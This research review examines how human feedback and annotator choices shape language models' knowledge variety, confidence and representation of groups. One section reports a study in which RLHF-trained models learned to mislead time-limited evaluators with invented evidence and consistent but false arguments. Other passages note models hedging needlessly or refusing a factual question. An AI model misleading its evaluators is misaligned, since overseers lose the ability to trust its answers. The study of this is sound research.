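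In the larger test, ten models had to name a well-known person in one of six professions, in formats such as a short article, a poem or just a name. Each model answered each of the 36 prompts 100 times. Kirsten and colleagues checked the names against Wikipedia's lists and had GPT-4o assess any that were missing. Together, the models named 70 physicists, equal to about 6 percent of the 1,077 on Wikipedia's list. For the other professions, the figure ranged from 2 percent for composers to 24 percent for women philosophers. When asked for a short article about a physicist, Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking all 100 times.

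These percentages make the models look narrower than they are. The prompts ask for someone well known, and few of the 4,983 composers on Wikipedia's list are well known. People might also choose Einstein or Hawking most of the time, but the study has no human answers for comparison. The check covers only who the answer is about, so a story about Einstein full of invented details would count as valid.

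Comparing each model with itself is more informative. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish the variety a model shows by default from the variety users can get by asking for it. When asked 100 times for a short article about a well-known chemist, GPT-5.2 produced only one valid name. When each new request listed the people already used and told the model to avoid them, it produced 81. The model could name these chemists, but someone who asked only once would almost never see them.

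Ordinary follow-up questions produce about as many different valid names as a list of exclusions. Across all prompts and models, ten separate requests produced an average of 2.9 different valid names. Asking "Can you suggest a different person?" nine times in one conversation produced 8.2, and listing the names to exclude produced 7.8. Raising the temperature had little effect. It changed the wording of Gemini 3 Flash's stories about a chemist, but they were still about Antoine Lavoisier.

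Pressing a model for more answers can also produce falsehoods. Over 100 rounds of exclusions, Gemini 3 Flash gave 88 valid names on average. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, gave 26, and 71 percent of its names were invalid. For example, it offered Aristotle as a well-known woman philosopher. Asking for variety is therefore safe only while the model has valid answers left.

The default results also help address the doubt about small models in Wright's study. The five models with up to 8 billion parameters averaged 3.3 valid names in ten attempts, and the other five averaged 2.4. Small models thus seem somewhat more varied by default, even when invented people are excluded.

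Kirsten and colleagues distinguish variety of knowledge from the representation of groups. Suppose the tenants' descendants and the landowner's family each know ten true things about Velin. A model that always states the same fact from each group represents both but leaves out eighteen of the twenty facts. If another model states all ten of the family's facts and none of the descendants', it shows more variety of knowledge but represents only one group.

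### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that models all give similar answers comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with 50 answers per model to each request. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request averaged above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page.

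In their main example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. The answers appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. The researchers say the causes of the similarity remain unclear, and mention shared training data and text generated by other models as possibilities.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures are hard to interpret without a better comparison. A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme next to the 0.11 or so between answers to unrelated requests, but two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers that shared a request but not an idea, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief.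 Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

Some of the effect remains in this stricter comparison. Answers to the same request exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas do. The river metaphor appeared in 90 percent of the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 models, an even larger share than the original illustration suggests. Weaving appeared in only 3 percent, so the remaining answers used various rare metaphors and did not form a second cluster. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

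The researchers couldn't establish whether people's answers are any more varied. When they tried to collect human answers online, they suspected that language models had written most of them. People may also tend to compare time to a river, which is one of the oldest human metaphors for it.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the prompt makes answers more varied. With their strongest rewordings, such as asking the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the answers they could classify to about 35 percent. However, they could classify fewer answers with these prompts, and the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly.

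### Whether variety is rising or falling

Wright and colleagues say their upward trend counters the pessimism of *Artificial Hivemind*. But most of the trend disappeared when they applied that paper's method to the model answers in their own study. Whole-answer similarity changed little over time, except for Gemma 1 and GPT-5, and they found no effect of retrieval or model size on it.

Other studies have found a decline in variety. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, measuring differences between models from different companies with one answer per prompt. When models were asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. *The One-Word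 Census* (2026), which compares the answers of 105 models, also reports that newer releases tend to make more conventional choices, but the correlation is weak (−0.27), and the latest Claude models have moved away from the consensus again.

The names that Kirsten and colleagues collected point the same way. These are the average numbers of different valid names in ten default answers:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
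|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 3.5 | Gemini 3 Flash: 1.9 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B: 3.5 | Llama 4 Scout: 2.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-3B: 4.0 | Qwen3-4B: 2.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 2.5 | GPT-5.2: 2.2 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral-7B: 2.9 | Ministral 3 8B: 3.2 |

Four of the five newer models were less varied by default than their predecessors, although the difference for OpenAI is small and Llama 4 Scout is larger as well as newer than its predecessor. Gemini 3 Flash could name more people than Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaging 88 valid names with exclusions compared with about 64, but it chose from fewer of them when not asked for variety.

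The studies may disagree because Wright's 200 different requests draw out more of what a model knows, while repeating one request shows what it usually says. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. It compared models released between 2024 and 2026 on 25 measures of content, wording and layout. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly, 17 showed that a model's own answers to a prompt had become more alike.

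Qiu and colleagues found the opposite trend between models, with 14 of 21 measures showing greater differences. Their findings are consistent with Patel's result, because whole-answer similarity, the measure Patel and colleagues used, was among those that showed models converging. That measure is also a rough guide to content. Its correlation with people's judgements of whether two answers mean the same was 0.42, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches answers sentence by sentence. But many of the other measures concern style, and putting the same facts about Velin under different headings doesn't widen the range of knowledge.

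### Knowledge collapse

Wright and colleagues chose their measure partly to test a prediction about society that the economist Andrew Peterson calls "knowledge collapse". In this process, people increasingly get information through AI systems that pass on only part of it, until the rest drops out of use. The process could reinforce itself if models learn from, or retrieve, web pages that other models wrote. The rising scores are evidence against a collapse in the models' own output so far, but web search still scores higher, so people might lose some variety by giving it up. Neither result measures whether people now know a narrower range of things.

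Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated language models training on one another's output. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its share. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among them for the next round of training. After each round, the researchers tested how well the models predicted human-written text.

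A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly when trained on its own output. The group of four models had the best average over ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly but improved, and it did best when a larger type of model was used. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original text in each round slowed the decline but barely changed which group did best.

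Hodel and West suggest that models trained on different data can correct one another's errors. Their main experiments used models with about 125 million parameters, far smaller than current chatbots, and involved no preference training. The experiments measured how well models predict text, so the results don't show how many different true claims survived.

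## What annotators reward and how they disagree

An annotator comparing two answers may already know which is true, look it up, or judge by how the answers sound. This depends partly on whom the developer hires and what instructions the annotators get.

### The InstructGPT annotators

For one early annotation team, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies training data. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank model answers by quality and write replies to delicate prompts. The researchers had done the flagging and ranking themselves, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. They also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, because for legal reasons they couldn't hire by demographic group. None of these criteria measured how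 well candidates could check facts.

Only 19 contractors answered a survey about their backgrounds. Of these, 22 percent were Filipino (about four people), 22 percent Bangladeshi (about four) and 17 percent American (about three). Three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had an undergraduate or master's degree. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes a survey of 21 of OpenAI's annotators for an earlier project, who were more likely to be White and American.

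To save money, OpenAI assigned most comparisons to only one contractor each. It also told contractors to skip tasks they lacked the expertise to judge. A contractor who followed that rule might have skipped a biography of Marta Velin, and the reward model would not have been trained on it. One who judged it anyway would have decided alone whether her hymns counted for or against the answer.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether other people would have chosen differently. They hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. They agreed with one another 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the first group. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the annotators. These models predicted those annotators' choices 72.4 percent of the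 time and the remaining fifth's choices 69.6 percent of the time. Within this pool of workers, it made little difference who did the judging, but the tests can't show whether people outside the pool would agree.

The instructions may have mattered more. The reward model learned from comparisons that contractors made under the rule that put helpfulness first, not the later one that put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Even the later rule allowed a much more helpful answer to rank higher if it was only slightly less truthful and the subject wasn't high-stakes, such as medicine or law.

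The researchers also told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and listed several, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Annotators' instructions can therefore make a model too cautious as well as falsely confident.

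### What is public about current practice

According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. Developers typically buy the data from specialist companies, which deliver it in weekly batches. A small contract might last six weeks and cost about $500,000, and it comes with long instructions on priorities and unusual cases. As of 2026, no open model has come with all its human preference data and a description of how the developer collected it. The largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets.

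*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose their models' values and data, reports no further information on annotators for GPT-4 and OpenAI's follow-up work. Without this information, outsiders can't judge whether the annotators had the time or knowledge to check the responses they compared.

### How a confident tone hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what a single quality score captures. They recruited native English speakers through the website Prolific. One group marked news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5.

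Refusal lowered the overall score more than any other error. Factual mistakes lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would learn that a wrong answer scores higher than no answer, which is a stronger form of the incentive that right-or-wrong grading creates.

The annotators who marked errors weren't reliable either. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired an answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. Although irrelevance doesn't make an answer's claims false, annotators marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers, probably because a bad overall impression affected their judgement of everything else.

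A second experiment used hidden instructions to make the models write either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". The three researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, but more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

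The researchers knew what they hoped to find, so their own ratings are an imperfect standard. Their other results are less conclusive. Assertiveness and overall quality had a 0.68 correlation, but good answers may sound more assertive anyway. Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

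### Dislike of expressed uncertainty

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined whether annotators reward confidence or penalize doubt by searching four public preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I think". Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95 percent compared with 2.72 percent. In direct comparisons, plain statements did best and hedged ones worst. The annotators seem to have disliked hedging without being drawn to emphatic language.

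These differences are small and may not all be a matter of taste. A model may hedge more when it knows less, so annotators could have rejected some hedged answers because they were worse in other respects. Zhou and colleagues did not compare hedged and plain versions of the same answer in the human data.

They did something closer to that with a public reward model fitted to these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that expressed different levels of confidence. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged statements means that annotators would choose the plain one 99.7 percent of the time. Real annotators showed a much weaker preference. The reward model had apparently exaggerated their mild dislike of hedging before reinforcement learning could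 amplify it further.

The GPT-3 family changed in the same way. The base model and the supervised version used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the version trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty.

Hedges are useful to readers when they are accurate. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues had people decide whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. People relied on plain and emphatic answers about 90 percent of the time and looked up about 90 percent of the hedged ones. When the hedges reliably marked wrong answers, players soon made almost perfect decisions. In another version, the AI gave five confident wrong answers early on and was accurate about its confidence afterwards, but players made the right decision in only 86 percent of the later rounds. When the AI instead began by needlessly hedging five correct answers, later decisions were 98 percent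 correct. Each version had only 25 players, all from the United States. A later study, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), found this overreliance in English, German, French, Japanese and Mandarin.

Recent work on the preference for certainty has focused on reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that every reward model it tested significantly preferred direct wrong answers to wrong answers that admitted uncertainty, whereas an unbiased model should prefer the latter. Correcting for this bias made the models reward hedging more, especially on questions they would otherwise have got wrong. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites another study that found a bias towards certainty in both a reward model and a model trained with DPO. These results suggest that the bias persists in developers' tools, but they don't show whether today's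 professional annotators share it.

Experts might be less susceptible to tone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) at least shows that they can judge differently from crowdworkers. In one set of conversations, experts found strong signs of a particular kind of empathy in 20 percent of cases, whereas crowdworkers found them in 50 percent. But empathy ratings can't be checked against a correct answer, so we can infer little from the gap about how well either group would spot a false date.

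### Models that learn to convince annotators

Training can also make errors harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, a model based on Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, gave them three minutes per question and paid them double for a correct verdict.

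The model was trained with two reward models. One imitated judgements that people had previously made, without a time limit, about similar arguments. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. In a separate programming task, the reward was an automatic check that imitated how people test code.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in answers that evaluators approved | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
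|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved. On the reading task, they learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

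The time limit probably exaggerated the effect. Most people need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of that length, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also small. But professional annotators who compare long answers may not read every source either, and one of the rewards that produced the misleading arguments came from careful, untimed judgements.

### From annotators' tastes to lost claims

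Suppose a model has only weak evidence that Marta Velin wrote hymns. It can state that she did, state that she may have, or omit the claim. The hedged version best reflects the evidence, but annotators who dislike hedging will mark it down. Because training amplifies a majority's preference, even a narrow majority against the hedged version could make it much less common.

How annotators treat the other two versions determines what replaces the hedged one. If they trust a plain statement, the model learns to assert that Velin wrote hymns, and to assert its false impressions in the same tone. If they distrust unfamiliar claims they can't check, it learns to leave the hymns out. The same dislike of hedging can therefore increase hallucination on one subject and narrow the range of knowledge on another.

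When a question asks for someone's year of birth, a model that leaves out the year is declining to answer. Hosking's annotators penalized declining to answer more than any other fault, so guessing would be the best strategy for a model trained on their scores.

Telling annotators to reward caution can weaken these pressures, as InstructGPT's evasive answer about the pumpkin suggests. These studies make the mechanism plausible but don't show how many true claims it removes, because none of them followed individual claims through training.

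### How judgements vary with background

The annotators in these experiments shared some tastes, but people from different backgrounds also want different things from a model. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey, then talked to several of 21 language models about subjects they chose. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, and its participants include large samples from Britain and the United States that roughly match each country's census.

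Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of such qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were deeply divided on whether it should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and answers spread across the scale. These ratings were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for choosing an answer, so someone who rated factuality highly may still have chosen on other grounds.

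Model rankings varied by region. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower in the United States. Some of this variation could reflect what people asked about, since older participants, for example, talked more about elections. But people also disagreed when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

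Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When 100 White Americans chose, the average American was slightly better off than when a representative 100 did, but Americans who weren't White were worse off. An average score can therefore rise while one group's experience gets worse. No model in the US sample had more than a 45 percent chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer.

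PRISM provides little evidence about factual knowledge. The researchers steered most conversations towards values and controversy and told the models to keep answers to 50 words, which leaves almost no room for unfamiliar details. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people.

For Google's *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnic groups each rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After removing 19 careless raters, the researchers had 104 ratings per conversation, compared with the usual three to five. They counted a rating as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or breaches of policy. Overall, raters judged 60 percent of the conversations safe and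 33 percent unsafe, and were unsure about the rest.

Safety experts at Google disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 percent of the conversations. They rated 30 percent unsafe when the majority had rated them safe, and 4 percent safe when the majority had rated them unsafe. A developer who replaced the crowd with these experts would get a much stricter model. But the experts had also written the rating guidelines, so the difference may reflect their knowledge of company policy more than their ability to recognize danger.

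Aroyo and colleagues also found that some ethnic groups agreed among themselves more than others did. Latino raters agreed most by one measure, and White raters agreed most by two others.

### Ratings that change from one occasion to the next

Annotators sometimes disagree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often have no settled preference and make one up when asked, as people do in opinion polls. In the PRISM dataset, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same participant. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20 percent of the pairs. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

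This doesn't always mean the rater had no real preference. PRISM's participants rated several answers side by side and never saw the numbers behind the slider, so the same greeting might look better or worse depending on the answers next to it. In the comparisons that RLHF normally uses, only the order of the answers would count.

Ghafouri and colleagues found stronger evidence in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were. Three pairs of requests differed only in wording, yet 17 percent of the ratings for these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person rated the harm of a request for help disabling a reactor's safety controls at 100, then rated a reworded version at zero.

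Annotators who were more consistent than average also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of requests. Age, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid it by recruiting from different groups.

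Filtering for consistency may partly select for severity, because someone who rates every request close to 100 will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. There is some evidence that correcting labels can help. *RLTHF* (2025) describes an experiment on two older preference datasets in which researchers reversed the 20 to 25 percent of human choices that a model scored as wrong. Models trained on the altered data improved more than models trained on the original choices, which suggests that many of the original choices were mistakes. However, the same procedure would also reverse the choice of a rare annotator who knew something the others didn't.

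### How little of the evidence concerns facts

When annotators disagree about a fact, such as a person's year of birth, developers should check which answer, if any, is correct. They can reasonably try to represent both sides of a disagreement about whether a conversation is offensive, because that question may have no right answer.

The PluriHarms ratings concern only harm. The PRISM researchers asked each participant for six conversations, two of them on any subject, and those two more often turned to neutral matters such as recipes and travel. But their comparisons between groups use overall ratings of answers, not judgements of whether the claims were true. DICES raters judged whether each conversation contained misinformation, but Aroyo and colleagues report only the combined safety verdicts. The figures for differences between groups, and the 18.6 percent for unstable ones, therefore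 can't be used to estimate how often annotators disagree about what is true.

The few direct measurements suggest that people find facts hard to judge. In Hosking's study, annotators agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports a similar difficulty among crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a summary contained any factual error, but only 0.19 on whether it misrepresented something in the source. Differences in background knowledge can't easily explain the low agreement, because the crowdworkers only had to check the summary against the source.

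Personal attitudes may also affect factual checks. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI system had suggested, a task with objectively right answers. Their attitudes to AI influenced how they treated the suggestions, and they showed a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, which saved them work. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

Careful checking won't settle every factual disagreement. An annotator from a tenant family and one who has read the landowner's history could both research who planned Velin's protest and still disagree, because they would consult different sources. To measure that kind of disagreement, researchers would have to ask people from both communities to judge the same factual claims and record the evidence each person used.

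## Trials that changed whose preferences were used

If annotators with different backgrounds reward different answers, a developer could change what a model says by changing who judges its answers. Several groups have tried this, partly because of evidence that ordinary tuning makes a model's answers less like the public's.

### The match with public opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center and compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of respondents who chose it. For a question with N options in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", the match is

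$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If half the respondents choose the first of four options and half choose the second, a model that always chooses the first has a distance of 0.5 and a match of 0.83.

These are the average scores for a base model, davinci, and for text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with human feedback:

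| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people that Santurkar and colleagues describe is only relative, because the match got worse for all four groups in the table, though less so for the liberal and the wealthy. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave more than 99 percent of its probability to a single option, usually one that was popular among liberals and moderates. It chose the answer approving of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, a higher approval rate than in any large group of Americans, including Democrats.

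This result is expected from the standard training objective when annotators disagree. However, AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to its base models, and neither company had fully described its training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match slightly, but the gaps between groups remained.

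A later study used matched pairs. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, had three base models and their tuned versions answer 59 Pew questions about the economy in their own words, as if in an interview. A judge model assigned each answer to one of the poll's options. In a second test, the models estimated directly what share of people would choose each option. The table gives the average error, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match the real poll:

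| Model | Interviews: base | Interviews: tuned | Estimates: base | Estimates: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Spreading the answers evenly over the options would have given an error of 27.1 percent, so even the base models matched the public poorly by this measure. They did better on the Wasserstein distance, which treats near misses as smaller errors. In the interviews, the tuned models did much worse than an even spread, but two of the three gave better direct estimates than their base models.

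When asked, the tuned models could often correctly report how Americans divide on a question, but their own answers showed little of that division. Kirsten and colleagues found the same gap between what a model can list on request and what it says by default.

### Dialects, languages and countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, followed two base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, through the training that produced four chat models. Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences, while the other three learned from GPT-4's.

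In the test of English dialects, models read transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it, and then had to supply the word. The base models got about 5 or 8 percent right, whether the players were American, Indian or Nigerian. After SFT, one version of Mistral gained 29 points on the American transcripts, 20 on the Nigerian ones and 15 on the Indian ones. Every dialect gained, but across the chat models the gap between dialects grew from about one point to as much as 17. Preference training changed the results far less than SFT did, so choosing different annotators would probably not have closed most of this gap.

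SFT data also seem to explain the results for languages. About 13 percent of the examples used for Tülu 2 were not in English, although its developers meant to train an English assistant. When tested on finding answers in a supplied passage, Tülu 2 improved in most of nine languages. Zephyr's examples were 99.9 percent English, and it got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, which accounted for just 71 of Tülu 2's examples. Both this test and the dialect game supply the text a model needs, so they measure understanding more than the range of knowledge.

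Ryan and colleagues also used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Llama 2 matched Nigerian opinion 2.5 points better than American opinion, while Llama 2 Chat matched American opinion 3.5 points better than Nigerian opinion. All the tuned models moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not significantly relative to opinion in Germany or Australia.

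The last test examined the reward model behind one of the four, Starling. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit that ask for an opinion about countries, such as which has the best flag, and used the reward model to score answers naming each of 181 countries. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with American attitudes in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the language model trained with this reward model did not adopt the ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of its base model. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to preference training not including such questions.

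If they are right, a biased reward model matters mainly on subjects that the training prompts cover. A reward model that penalizes the tenants' account of Marta Velin's protest might have little effect if no prompt is related to the subject. Likewise, recruiting annotators from tenant families would help little unless someone also wrote prompts about tenants.

### Rules written by a sample of Americans

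Of the trials that tried to change whose preferences count, only one tested factual knowledge, and none measured how many different true claims a model states.

The exception is a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology. It builds on Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers using a written list of principles, called a constitution, and its choices serve as preference data. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to supply the principles. The sample reflected the population by age, gender, income and geography, but the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

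Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant or unusable, which left 275. One rejected statement was that the AI should be up to date with current events. A constitution can't give a model new information, so the process couldn't act on requests about what the model should know.

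To choose among the rest, software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement s then received a score for "group-aware consensus", the product of the rates of agreement in each group g:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement had to score about 0.72 to pass. If 95 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other agreed with it, it would score 0.67 and fail, even if the second group was small.

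*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula lets a dissenting group block a principle that most people want, but not add one of its own. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 20 percent in the other scores only 0.19. A community too small or too scattered to form a group in the voting data can't even block a principle.

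Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public model used the participants' principles, and the Standard model used Anthropic's own. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public one put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

On the knowledge test MMLU, the Public model scored 72.3 percent and the Standard model 72.4 percent. Their scores in grade-school mathematics were also almost equal. Letting the public write the rules therefore did no visible harm to the model's stored knowledge. However, a multiple-choice score gives little evidence of whether a model would volunteer a fact or decline to state it in conversation.

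The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. On the questions from Santurkar and colleagues, it matched American opinion slightly less well than the Standard model, scoring two to three points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the Public model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants seem to have wanted an impartial assistant, which would explain why it declined more often.

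The Public model seemed more willing to answer questions of evidence. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. In this case, changing who wrote the rules changed whether the model stated a well-established fact. But two of the researchers wrote the prompts specifically to bring out differences between the models, and the team reports only examples, without saying how often the models differed.

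One of the public's principles was that the model should prefer the answer "least likely to provide information without high confidence" in its validity, which is close to a rule against hallucination. Huang and colleagues did not compare how often the two models hallucinated, so it is unknown whether the principle reduced hallucination or whether it also made the model withhold true claims.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

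OpenAI has asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (2025) later reported on a survey of about the same size. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices.

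A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched those of participants about 80 percent of the time, and agreement was high on principles such as expressing uncertainty. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Rules about such criticism affect factual claims as well as tone, because how firmly a model may reject a conspiracy theory partly determines what it will say about the evidence.

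OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some and set others aside. It did not retrain a model or check the final proposals with participants. The survey therefore measured how far a sample of people agreed with a document, but not whether following their wishes would make a model's answers more accurate or wider-ranging.

A second round used the criteria for a good answer that participants had also written and rated for each prompt in the first survey. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts, along with a condensed version that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. They acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects dominant views.

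One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. A participant wanted the answer to include "relevant Islamic context" explaining why people there accept the practice, while another criterion said to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The condensed version drops the request for Islamic context and keeps four other criteria: a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality, and simple analogies. Rewarding a model for meeting those four would not encourage it to include the religious background, although that background is factual and arguably helps explain the economics.

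Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one slightly more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers also scored several GPT-5 models, but they did not test accuracy or train any model on the criteria. Many participants asked for statistics and citations, and an answer with invented statistics could appear to meet that request.

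OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

### Why the candidate answers matter

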